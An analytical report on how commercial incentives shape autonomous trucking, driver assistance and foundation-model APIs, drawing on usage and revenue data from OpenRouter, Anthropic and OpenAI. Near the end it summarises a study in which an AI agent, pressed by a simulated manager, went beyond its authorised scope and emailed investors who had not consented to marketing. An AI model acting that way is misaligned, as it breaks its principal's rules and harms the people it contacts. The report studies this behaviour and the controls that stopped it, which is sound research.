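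Atlas had two driverless trucks in December 2024, 20 a year later, 28 in the spring of 2026 and 35 by the end of June. Wallace (2026), in *Kodiak AI Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*, counts 37 by the end of September. Growth has been slower than planned. Quartr's *Kodiak AI (KDK) Q3 2025 earnings summary* gave a target of 100 trucks by the end of 2026, but Kodiak now expects to reach 100 by mid-2027.

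Kodiak's revenue was $1.1 million in the last quarter of 2025, $1.8 million in the following quarter and $3 million in the third quarter of 2026. The latest figure includes a one-off $0.5 million from defence work. Kodiak also has a contract to put its system into an uncrewed vehicle for the US Marine Corps. Its revenue was higher before the sand business grew. Kodiak AI (2026) reports $14.9 million for 2024 and $3.8 million for 2025. Most of the 2024 revenue came in the last quarter and cannot have come from the two trucks that started work in December.

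Hauling sand does not fund Kodiak's highway project either. In the third quarter of 2026 the company used up $38 million more cash than it took in, over twelve times its revenue, and investors cover the difference. The oilfield work may matter more as a way to show investors and future customers that Kodiak can run trucks with nobody inside. If so, the prospect of raising money drew Kodiak to the oilfield, along with Atlas's fees. This is plausible, but none of Kodiak's public statements shows that it chose sand for that reason.

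Kodiak was still preparing to launch its driverless highway service on 7 December 2026, according to Guthrie's *Kodiak publishes Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for driverless trucks* (2026). It plans to run five trucks for IKEA on a 219-mile stretch of the interstate between Dallas and Houston. The launch date had already moved from late 2024 to the second half of 2026, which Kodiak AI gave in its results for the third quarter of 2025, and then to the end of 2026. In September, the trucks on that route were completing their runs with a safety observer on board who did not need to take over, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026).

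Kodiak responds to the suspicion that it has drifted from its stated purpose by arguing that its work on easy routes builds the system for hard ones. Kodiak AI (2026) says that it uses a single AI architecture for every kind of work, and that its safety case for long-haul trucks builds on the one it completed for the oilfield. By the company's measure, 84% of the long-haul case was materially complete in February 2026, 93% at the end of August and 99% by November.

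This argument has some merit. Before any highway service, Kodiak had to learn how to dispatch trucks with no human inside and fit them into a customer's daily operations, and it could learn much of that in the oilfield. Hauling sand also did not replace its ordinary freight work, which it has continued with safety drivers for companies such as J.B. Hunt and Werner. In October it announced a binding agreement to equip 75 long-haul trucks for a carrier called DTL Transport.

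But Kodiak writes a separate safety case for each environment, so it in effect accepts that success in the oilfield does not prove that a truck is safe on an interstate. CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026), a Chinese report on Kodiak's latest safety assessment, describes the nearly two years of driverless experience as low-speed operation. A truck at highway speed has to detect a stopped car from much further away, and it meets far more traffic. The completion percentage does not prove that the trucks are safe there either, because Kodiak decides what counts as complete and the percentage measures finished paperwork and testing rather than crashes avoided.

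The unfinished safety case suggests that the highway launch is late because the capability took longer to develop than Kodiak expected. If Kodiak had finished the work but kept its trucks in the oilfield because hauling sand paid better, that would be strong evidence of commercial pull. Hauling sand may still have added to the delay by taking up engineers' time, but only internal records could show how much.

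The postponement means the public has yet to see the promised benefit. Trucks on remote leases can relieve a shortage of drivers in the oilfield, but they do little for the safety of people on the interstate. Judging by Kodiak's targets, this will change slowly. Kodiak wants 200 driverless trucks in commercial use by the end of 2027, and if Atlas has its 100 by then, half the fleet will still be hauling sand. Kodiak expects long-haul trucks to make up a large majority eventually, and is aiming for 5,000 trucks overall by the end of 2029.

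### From robotaxis to driver assistance

In December 2024, General Motors (GM) stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, and moved the engineering work to driver assistance for the cars it sells. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and the growing competition. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

This is fairly direct evidence of commercial pull, since the company itself cited the cost. But the decision also followed a serious accident in October 2023, when a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California then suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Without the accident, GM might have judged the same costs differently. Cruise's wider safety record does not help settle this, because IIHS counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report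 to the police but had no mileage data to calculate a rate.

GM appears to have replaced its goal of self-driving, because its customers now buy a product that needs a driver. The company has since said that in 2028 it will sell a car that lets the driver look away from the road on highways. If it does, GM may have only postponed self-driving, though it would still have abandoned the robotaxi service.

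Carmakers that sell driver assistance aren't selling the benefit that robotaxi makers promised, which was to replace the distracted or drunk driver. GM's Super Cruise is a "Level 2" system, which steers and controls speed while a human stays alert and ready to take over. It still depends on the driver and can make the job harder because, as IIHS points out, supervising a machine is monotonous and many drivers trust it too much. Waymo's crash figures therefore can't be used to judge the safety of supervised systems.

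Tesla has built a large business on supervised driving. In January 2026 it told investors that about 1.1 million customers had paid for Full Self-Driving, nearly 70% of them with a single upfront payment. If the rest all paid the American price of $99 a month, they would bring in about $390 million a year. Tesla then moved to selling the system only by subscription. Customers who paid thousands of dollars upfront were partly paying for what Tesla promised the car would do later, while subscribers pay each month for what it does now. Tesla earns that subscription money even if the car never drives unsupervised.

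This weakens one commercial reason to finish the original project, though a car that needed no supervision could presumably sell for more, and Tesla has kept working on one. As with Kodiak, the technology arrived later than the company had said it would, but that alone does not show that subscriptions caused the delay.

American regulators have found that some drivers do not supervise the system as required. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings, and NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the warnings were enough.

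Most of the Level 2 crash reports that American regulators receive concern Teslas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet, so the number of crashes does not show how dangerous Tesla's systems are compared with others. In a more specific finding about misuse, NHTSA described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and warned that the name itself might lead drivers to trust it too much.

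## What are foundation model APIs used for, and which uses bring in the money?

A company that sells a model through an API knows much less about what its customers want from it than Tesla knows about buyers of Full Self-Driving. It may sell the same model to a bank, a games studio and a hospital, and it bills all three by the token. Somebody has to sort their requests by subject to learn what they use the model for, and then match the requests to the bills to learn which uses bring in the money.

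Much of the public evidence on use comes from Anthropic and from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. In both datasets, programming is the largest use of proprietary models, which outsiders can reach only through a service the developer controls or licenses. People who choose open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, ask more often for role-play. Anthropic's accounts suggest that programming also brings in much of its money. Science and medicine, which developers often present as AI's greatest benefits, probably account for only a few per cent of API revenue, though this estimate is partly guesswork.

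### What people ask for through OpenRouter

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. They work for OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had only metadata about each request, such as its time, the model that answered it and the number of tokens it used, and never saw the text.

The researchers identified the subject of a request from labels that OpenRouter adds to about 0.25% of prompts and responses. A Google classifier reads up to the first 1,000 characters of a prompt and assigns it to subjects such as programming or role-playing games, each with a confidence score. The researchers discarded labels that scored below 0.5 and grouped the rest into broad categories. OpenRouter began to label requests consistently only in May 2025, so the findings about tasks cover about seven months,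 up to the end of November.

By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens on the platform. About 52% of those tokens went to role-play and 15–20% to programming, the second-largest use. Across all models, open and proprietary, programming had grown to more than half of tokens. The paper puts programming at about 11% in "early 2025", but that figure predates the consistent labels, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

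These figures allow a rough estimate of how proprietary models are used. If open-weight models handle 33 of every 100 tokens, about 17 of those 33 are role-play. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that proprietary models handled 42% of all role-play tokens in the latest weeks, which would be another 12 of every 100 tokens. A similar subtraction gives the figures for programming.

| Use | Tokens on open-weight models | Tokens on proprietary models |
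|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 17 | 12 |
| Programming | 6 | 44 |
| Everything else | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 33 | 67 |

By this estimate, programming accounts for about two thirds of the tokens on proprietary models and role-play for less than a fifth. The table combines figures from slightly different weeks and leaves out requests that fitted no category, so differences of a few tokens are not meaningful. But the contrast between the two kinds of model is too large for these approximations to explain.

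Measuring use in tokens gives programming a larger share than counting requests would. Programmers often send the model a large part of a codebase along with the question, and programming requests were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming uses half of all tokens, it makes up only a fifth to a quarter of requests. Tokens are the better guide to revenue because customers pay for them, while requests are closer to how often people turn to a model for help.

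OpenRouter is less representative of how people use language models than the paper claims in calling it "a representative lens." Its customers are people and firms who want to switch between models. The data leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. OpenRouter also labels requests only from customers who have agreed to it in return for a discount. A hospital with confidential records would probably refuse, while someone playing a fantasy game might agree to get the lower price. If so, the labelled sample contains too much role-play and too little medicine.

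### Role-play

Aubakirova and colleagues' role-play category includes role-playing games, everything that Google's classifier marks as adult content, and some kinds of creative dialogue. The 52% therefore covers both Dungeons & Dragons games and sexual conversations with an invented partner, and the paper's total does not separate the two. The category may also include some requests by mistake, because many apps begin each request with instructions that give the model a character to play. A classifier given only the first 1,000 characters could mislabel a language tutor playing a waiter as a game.

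Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that people choose open-weight models for role-play because content filters often constrain these models less. The trend fits this explanation, as proprietary models' share of role-play tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by the autumn. But open-weight models also improved quickly over those months, and many are cheap, so users had other reasons to switch. These figures are also shares, so the total amount of role-play on proprietary models may still have grown.

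Role-play also happens on closed models and outside OpenRouter. Anthropic found that only 13% of the conversations that produced creative writing in its Claude chat app were for work. Fan fiction, invented worlds and poetry dominated the personal ones.

Developers' broad missions neither mention nor exclude fantasy games and artificial companions. Role-play is best described as spread, since nothing suggests that it displaced another use. It is less clear whether role-play is a case of commercial pull. When someone pays for role-play on an open-weight model, the money goes first to the company that runs the model, which may not be the one that developed it. Half of a model's tokens could go to role-play and earn its developer nothing. Aubakirova and colleagues believe that developers have nonetheless noticed the demand and tuned some models for dialogue and consistent characters. That would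 be a design change that follows use, but it would count as commercial pull only if the developers made it for the money.

### What Anthropic's customers do

Anthropic publishes its own usage figures in its Economic Index reports. The company uses automatic classifiers to match each conversation to a work task, and each task to the occupation that normally performs it, so a request to fix a bug counts as a programmer's task even if a teacher sent it.

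In the September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, coding made up about 44% of API traffic and 36% of conversations in the chat app. In the January 2026 edition, the ten most common tasks alone made up 32% of API traffic. By March 2026, customers were moving coding work from the chat app to the API, so data from the chat app alone could wrongly suggest that they were losing interest in using Anthropic's models for coding.

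The Index's 44% is a share of requests, while OpenRouter's figure of more than half is a share of tokens, so the two aren't directly comparable. If coding requests on Anthropic's API were also three to four times as long as others, coding would use 70% to 76% of its tokens. This estimate applies a ratio from one group of customers to another, so it could be well off, but it does show that a use can account for less than half of requests and still make up most of the bill.

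The June 2026 edition examined tokens directly, but only for work-related conversations in the chat app and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, not for the API. Anthropic found that conversations involving the tasks of better-paid occupations used more tokens. Marketing managers, for example, earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Across all occupations, conversations about the tasks of the best-paid third used about twice as many tokens each as those about the tasks of the worst-paid third.

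Anthropic estimates that differences in what people ask the model to make explain about 44% of the relationship between wages and tokens. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many, so one app took about as many tokens as fifteen explanations. In conversations about better-paid work, people also exchanged more messages with the model, and it wrote more each time.

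Anthropic says that cost tracks the value of the work, but the relationship is loose. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. This makes sense if people mostly ask short questions, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together. The answer may be worth a great deal to the person who asks, but it takes only a few sentences, so a company that bills by the token will earn little from it.

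### Where Anthropic's revenue comes from

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their first detailed view of its finances. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). An amended filing put revenue at $33.24 billion for the first nine months of the year, with about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to a CNBC report quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026). These figures are revenue already earned, not run rates.

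Most of this money comes from businesses that pay for what they use. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, calculates that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage through the API. Large customers matter most. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 2,000 pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. The same article reports that the five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months. That is about $8.3 billion, or an average of $1.7 billion each.

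These figures show who pays but not what for. Two others give some idea of how much depends on programming.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had a run-rate revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early 2026, over half of it from businesses (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) gives an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a margin of 8%, which implies revenue of about $12 billion. That leaves about $4 billion for the first quarter, or $16 billion annualized, so Claude Code brought in about 15% of Anthropic's revenue. This share includes some work that isn't programming, such as writing blog posts, but it omits what other companies pay through the API to run their own coding tools on Anthropic's models. Programming's full share must be considerably higher than 15%, though we can't calculate how much higher from these figures.

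The other figure is what Claude Enterprise, the version for large organisations, earns from users who don't use it for coding. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that they bring in less than $75 a month each on average. At that rate, Anthropic would have needed about 75 million such users to earn what it did in the third quarter. Most of its revenue therefore can't come from office workers who ask for summaries and slides. The most likely source is heavy spending by programmers and by software that sends requests all day, much of which is also for coding.

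Investors have drawn the same conclusion and regard it as a risk. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, credits the company with 54% of the business coding market and warns that its revenue would suffer if that market stopped growing or split among specialised tools. Lorica doubts that other office work will create similar demand, because companies often want more software when it becomes cheaper to write, but an insurer that processes claims faster does not get more claims to process. If Lorica is right, programming could remain the main source of revenue even after models become equally good at other work.

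The revenue figures also include sales through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which Lorica reports made up 48% of first-half revenue. The Economic Index includes only API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. Customers who buy through the marketplaces may use the models differently. For example, a hospital that already keeps its records with Amazon might prefer to buy its AI there too, and the Index would then understate medical use.

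Fried reports that customers who violated Anthropic's policies or terms of service accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Some outside experts believe that much of this was distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times and trains another model on the answers. A company that looked only at revenue would have counted these customers among its best. This doesn't show that Anthropic tolerated the violations for the money, since Lorica notes that the company identified these customers only later.

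Anthropic's proportions probably don't hold for OpenAI. A huge number of consumers use ChatGPT, so individual subscriptions may matter more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's models took more than 60% of spending on programming for most of the period that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, while OpenAI's share rose from about 2% in July 2025 to about 8% in November. The exact shares are uncertain because the paper describes the same chart as spending in one place and requests in another. The figures also leave out everyone who buys from OpenAI directly. They suggest that in 2025 programmers who were free to choose mostly chose Anthropic, and that OpenAI was gaining share.

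### How much goes to science and medicine?

Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it aims to "open new frontiers of discovery, and bring forth an age of miracles". A business that earns much of its money from debugging looks modest by comparison. To measure how far the business is from that aim, we would need to know what share of revenue comes from scientific and medical work.

Usage data put an upper limit on the share of tokens used for science and medicine. On OpenRouter, programming and role-play made up about four fifths of tokens in late 2025. The remaining fifth included science and medicine, along with translation, general knowledge, education and business writing. On Anthropic's API, if coding uses 70% to 76% of tokens, all other work uses 24% to 30%.

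To go from an upper limit to an estimate, we have to guess how much of the remainder is scientific or medical. If the share is between a tenth and a quarter, science and medicine use about 2% to 5% of tokens on OpenRouter and 2% to 8% on Anthropic's API. Revenue should be roughly in line with this, since customers pay by the token, but it could be lower. In the June 2026 data, 54% of Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, Anthropic's most capable and more expensive line of models, against 10% of conversations in the chat app and Cowork. Each token of coding may therefore earn more than a token of medical advice. (Discounts for text that a customer sends repeatedly work in the other direction, because programmers send the same code many times.)

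| Measure | Science and medicine | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 230 million a week on ChatGPT, for health alone | OpenAI's count |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | At most about 20%; perhaps 2–5% | Remainder after programming and role-play; the lower range is a guess |
| Tokens on Anthropic's API | At most about 30%; perhaps 2–8% | Remainder after coding; the lower range is a guess |
| Revenue | Probably close to the share of tokens, or lower | Billing by the token |

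Medicine thus ranks high by number of people but low by number of tokens, largely because medical questions are short. If one conversation in ten were a medical question that used a fifth as many tokens as each of the others, medical questions would use only about 2% of tokens. Many are also personal. Anthropic found that medical questions were among the requests that became more common at weekends, when people use the chat app less for work. People who ask them on a free plan pay nothing.

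A low share of revenue therefore shows that medical benefits bring in little money directly, not that developers have failed to deliver them. A developer that wanted to provide them would need a reason other than immediate income. Anthropic could replace most of the guesswork above with data, because it already sorts conversations by task and knows what its customers pay. The Index reports shares of conversations and relative numbers of tokens, and adding dollars would show how far paid use differs from overall use.

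### Does coding count as scientific work?

A developer could reply that this division is artificial because science depends on software. A biologist who asks a model to write a program that compares genomes is doing biology, but both OpenRouter and Anthropic would count the request as programming. Rijo quotes a similar example from Anthropic's prospectus, in which NASA engineers used Claude Code for planetary science by writing navigation commands for the Perseverance rover. This led to the first drive on Mars that an AI had planned.

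Anthropic's survey offers some evidence that task labels don't show who benefits. In the June 2026 edition, managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers evidently use Claude for much besides managing. If scientists do the same, counting scientific tasks will miss much of what scientists do with the model.

So the estimate of 2% to 8% understates AI's total contribution to science and medicine, but we can't tell by how much. Computer and mathematical occupations make up about 4% of American jobs but around 30% of Claude usage. Some programmers work for hospitals and laboratories, but most of those in America do not. The Claude Code requests that fall most at weekends concern the internal structure of software, faults in the connections between programs, and data storage. Those that rise most concern AI agents, automated trading and games.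 The requests that vary most over the week are not necessarily the most common, but none of these topics suggests medical work.

The reply could also be used to justify almost any sale. Nearly every organisation uses software, so a developer could claim that cheaper code benefits any field, including fields that its critics consider harmful. As with a mission to benefit humanity, no pattern of sales could contradict the claim. To make it testable, a developer would have to publish what share of its coding revenue comes from hospitals, universities and drug companies. The argument would be strong if that share were a fifth, but if it were a hundredth, the indirect route would add little to the direct one.

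Even a large share would not show how much patients gain, because software is only one part of medical progress. If programming and data analysis take one year of a ten-year drug project, a model that doubles the speed of that work saves six months, or 5% of the total. Clinical trials would take as long as before. A model that suggested a better drug to develop could save far more, and developers seem to mean something closer to this when they promise new discoveries.

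Coding can also subsidize other uses, because programmers' fees help pay for a general model that also answers questions about medicines. Richer clients can subsidize poorer ones at a microlender in the same way. One way to check is to see whether those other uses grow or shrink as coding grows. Health use on ChatGPT was already very large in January 2026, which doesn't suggest crowding out, but most of the coding revenue discussed here went to Anthropic, not to ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. A fairer test would track the absolute amount of scientific and medical use of Anthropic's models as its half-yearly revenue rose from $1.2 billion to $16.3 billion.

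## What do companies pay AI agents to do?

Businesses buy AI to assist their employees, mostly as chat products that answer employees' questions. But when they build a model into their own software, they usually give it whole tasks. By June 2026, agents also produced most of the text that OpenAI's enterprise customers got from its products. None of this shows whether employers kept their staff.

### Handing over a task or sharing it

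In automation, a person hands a task over to the AI system, while in augmentation they work on it with the system. The January edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) divides the two into five patterns. The two automation patterns are "directive" use, in which the user sets a task and the model completes it with minimal back-and-forth, and "feedback loops", in which the user hands over a task and corrects the result as needed. In the three augmentation patterns, the user asks for an explanation, improves a piece of work with the model, or asks for comments on their own work.

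Anthropic classifies the conversations by prompting Claude itself to read each anonymised transcript and choose the pattern that fits, if any does. "Translate this document" is clearly directive, but other cases are less clear. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual tone. Anthropic counts this as a feedback loop, and so as automation, though another reader might say that the user and Claude were working together. Different versions of Claude also classify some conversations differently, but Anthropic has found these effects to be modest.

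The API figures may also overstate automation, because Anthropic sees each API request as a single prompt and response, with nothing to link it to earlier ones. If an employee refines a report over ten messages in an app built on Claude, the exchange could appear as ten records, each of which might look like a task handed over to Claude.

### How much business use is automated?

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of a million sampled API transcripts showed automation and 12% augmentation, while the split in its chat app was nearly even. The API sample came from customers who made up about half of its direct API use. The gap is too wide to come from a few borderline cases. It makes sense because a company's software might send the model an invoice, receive the total and pass it to the accounting system, with no employee present to collaborate.

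The automated share was still about three quarters in November 2025. Office and administrative work had grown to 13% of API traffic, three percentage points more than in August. This work included sorting emails, processing invoices and booking appointments.

These tasks were often fairly small. Anthropic estimated that the average API task would have taken a person 1.7 hours without AI, compared with 3.1 hours in the chat app. Claude judged that it had succeeded at 49% of API tasks and 67% of tasks in the app, perhaps because people in a chat can clarify what they want. A business that automates a task may still need somebody to check or redo the work, and that person's time would not appear in the transcripts.

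By February 2026, automation had "decreased sharply" on the API, according to the March edition of the Index from Anthropic (2026), but augmentation had risen only slightly. Most of the lost share must have gone to records that fitted none of the five patterns. Claude Code may explain part of this, because it had come to produce a large share of API traffic and it splits a job into many smaller requests. A request to read one file, for example, is hard to label as either automation or augmentation. The fall in automation is therefore weak evidence that businesses had begun to work more closely with the model.

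### Customer service

Anthropic reports that customer service tasks are common in its API data, including automated support for payment and billing problems. It also found that Claude does a high share of customer service representatives' tasks in automated workflows. When a customer writes to such a system about a wrong charge, no employee takes part, so the system assists workers only if their employer keeps them on for other cases.

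Some businesses also use AI to help a person answer customers. Management tasks rose from 3% to 5% of conversations in Claude's chat app between August 2025 and February 2026, partly because more people asked for help with customers' questions. Somebody presumably reads the AI's draft here before sending it. So one company can automate the same kind of work that people at another do with AI's help.

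Anthropic says only that customer service jobs "may be more likely to change". A high share of automated use may also include experiments that companies later abandon. Klarna, for example, retreated from its "AI-first" policy.

Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions and found that those who automated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and their chances of finding a new job. But these people had mostly chosen to delegate their own work, unlike a support worker whose employer automates the queue of billing questions. The same respondents were more worried about others, and over a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job within a year.

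### Does the product change how much people delegate?

A task can be automated without giving the model much freedom. Someone who asks a model to translate a paragraph into French hands over the whole job, but the model has few decisions to make. If the request is for a website, the model has to choose the layout, the wording and much else. Anthropic calls this freedom "autonomy", and its classifier rates it from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme").

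In the June 2026 edition of the Index, Claude Code sessions scored on average 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat app and Cowork. They scored higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output that Anthropic compared.

Anthropic attributes about a third of this gap to people using Claude Code for different things, such as building more apps. The other two thirds, or about 0.25 points, comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of tasks. For example, when people write a blog post in the chat app or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for a blog post has a single human prompt.

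Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model in explaining the gap. Claude Code sessions run on Anthropic's most capable models far more often, and people might trust a more capable model with more decisions, which could also explain the gap. But when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, a less expensive line of models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

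A product's design could affect how involved users are in the work. A chat window normally shows the user each draft and waits for a reply, which makes it easy for the user to correct the work along the way. An agent that can open files, run programs and check the results can continue until it has finished. The developer decides how often the product stops to ask the user something, and can change this without changing the model.

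However, people choose which product to open, and someone may choose Claude Code because they already want to hand over a blog post. To test whether the product itself changes how much people hand over, Anthropic would have to give similar people the same tasks and assign the product at random. The average gap between products is also less than a tenth of the scale's range, although for blog posts people's involvement differs a great deal.

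In Anthropic's data for February 2026, experienced Claude users delegated less than newer users, though Anthropic had suggested they would automate more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that people who had used Claude for at least six months were 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give it an instruction, and more likely to work through a task with it. This may be partly because people who got poor results had stopped using Claude and so dropped out of the data.

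### What do OpenAI's enterprise customers use?

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) presents assistance as an earlier stage of business AI that leading firms are now moving beyond. In June 2026, OpenAI's agent Codex generated 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers received from Codex and ChatGPT combined. OpenAI still recommends that people review the agents' work, so this shift is compatible with its statement that "entirely automating everything" is not the future it wants. But the company is clearly encouraging customers to delegate more.

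The 64% overstates how often people use agents, because an agent's longer tasks produce more tokens. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 77%, because OpenAI counts everything Codex produces as agentic, even if an engineer supervises each step.

Much of this delegated work is technical. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, coding and operating computer systems or other agents make up nearly 75% of messages to the company's agents, while writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT. Codex is also spreading to other departments. Between February and the summer of 2026, its weekly users grew 108-fold in legal work and fivefold in engineering. OpenAI does not publish the starting numbers, so there may still be few legal users.

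OpenAI published a more detailed study at the same time, *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026). It covers firms that adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's paid workplace product, between January 2024 and March 2026. Agents produced little of the output in that period, so the study mostly shows how firms used a chat assistant.

Enterprise customers' output tokens rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025. The researchers used an automated classifier to identify what employees used it for, drawing on 8.7 million messages from 973 organisations, sent six months after each organisation had signed up. In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or other technical text with it, and nearly half did technical digital work. Early-career workers sent about eight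 or nine more messages a week than the average user in their own firm.

This is good evidence that many companies pay for a tool employees use in their own work. But the researchers did not measure what happened to the finished work or whether the firms later needed fewer people. An employee may find the assistant useful for a year and then lose their job because colleagues with the same assistant can do that work too.

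The study also does not establish whether the buyers earn more as a result. Among American public companies, those with higher revenue per employee were somewhat more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise. Among the adopters, however, Chatterji and colleagues found no statistically significant link between revenue per employee and any of their four measures of how heavily firms used it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, wrote that the return on companies' AI spending therefore remains unclear.

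The researchers compared each firm's ChatGPT use with its revenue per employee in the previous year, which tests whether firms that already earned more per worker went on to use ChatGPT more. The result therefore does not show that ChatGPT fails to raise revenue. To find out whether it raises revenue, the researchers would have to track firms' revenue after they adopted ChatGPT and compare it with revenue at similar firms that had not.

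Another comparison in the study looks more favourable to OpenAI. In 2025, the heaviest users tended to have higher revenue per employee than light users and non-adopters, even after the researchers adjusted for industry and size. But these firms may have been more productive before they became customers. The researchers also had a conflict of interest, as three were OpenAI employees and the company paid the other two, both academics, as contractors.

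### What happens when a manager wants more from an agent?

A company may give an agent a narrow purpose, but the employee who uses it may be under pressure to get more out of it. Voroshilov (2026) simulated this in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, using a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The agent could search a database of 415 invented contacts, look up their investments, read the firm's documents and send simulated emails.

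The agent's authorised task was to send a quarterly performance update to the firm's contacts who were current clients, counted as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version of the database, only 14 people met all three conditions.

Voroshilov gave the agent one of two sets of instructions. The first included the task and all three conditions. The second included only a statement that the agent helps "with client communications and quarterly reporting". Voroshilov meant the second set to represent a small firm where a compliance officer knows the rules but nobody has written them into the system.

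Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that too few people had received the update. In the longer version, the manager sent six such messages, including "I need a serious number by end of day." None told the agent to ignore a condition. If the agent asked whom to include, the manager replied with something like "Use your judgement".

Voroshilov measured whether the agent widened its search to include people outside the authorised group, and whether it then emailed any of them. Some of the invented records contradicted each other, so even an agent that searched correctly could email someone whose consent was in doubt. This happened in runs without any pressure, and Voroshilov counted such errors separately. The table covers 15 runs in each condition.

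| Instructions | Pressure | Runs with a widened search | Runs that contacted people out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose specified | Three messages | 15 | 2 |
| Purpose specified | Six messages | 15 | 4 |
| Purpose vague | Six messages | 15 | 13 |

If the wording of the instructions made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 4 and 13 would arise by chance about once in 400 such experiments. The breaches were also larger under the vague instructions, with the agent emailing up to 220 people, compared with at most 31 when the instructions specified the purpose.

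Of those 220 people, 131 (about 60%) had given no demonstrable consent to marketing. The paper reports this figure as 94%, which is about the share who failed at least one of the three conditions. Marketing to people without their consent can carry up to three years in prison under Hong Kong law.

Even with a clear purpose, the agent looked for more recipients in every run under pressure. It often then refused to email them, and in one run it cited the relevant privacy law, which nobody had mentioned. The agent could evidently recognise the problem, but it usually acted on that knowledge only when told the conditions.

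Voroshilov argues that the agent gave up whichever condition was easiest to drop, regardless of how serious the breach was. The results only partly support this. In a version of the database where dropping the investor condition would have added just a few people, the agent dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. But in the main version, the agent dropped the investor condition, which raised the pool to 94 people, when dropping consent would have raised it to 140. This suggests that it may have given consent some weight.

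Simple controls worked well. Voroshilov repeated the authorised purpose at every step, limited the search tool to eligible contacts, kept a log, and checked each email before it went out. In 15 runs with all four controls, the agent contacted nobody out of scope. With only the log and the final check, it tried to email ineligible people 2 to 12 times per run, and the check blocked every attempt.

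The experiment also shows a weakness in human review, which OpenAI recommends to its customers. Each email was accurate and well written, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. To find the problem, the reviewer would have had to compare the recipients with the list of people the firm was allowed to contact.

The experiment shows that this kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does in real companies. It covers one invented firm and one task, and nearly all the runs used one model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Two shorter runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed in a similar way. Voroshilov, who has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance, wrote the manager's messages and scored the results alone, though the code and logs are public.

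The experiment also didn't test the vague instructions without pressure. The agent might have emailed too many people even if the manager had been satisfied with the first result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pressure from the effect of missing rules. If missing rules are enough to cause the breach, writing them down is urgent even in firms where no manager is pressing for better results.

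## How do paying customers change what a developer builds and permits?

In Voroshilov's experiment, a manager's demands pushed an agent beyond its purpose. Paying customers can push a developer in a similar way, though more slowly and without anyone asking for a change. Customers' payments fund computing power and staff, which managers assign to the work most likely to keep those customers and attract similar ones. Staff then train and test the next model for that work, and customers who find it more useful buy more. This process, called customer pull, is one way commercial pull can operate.

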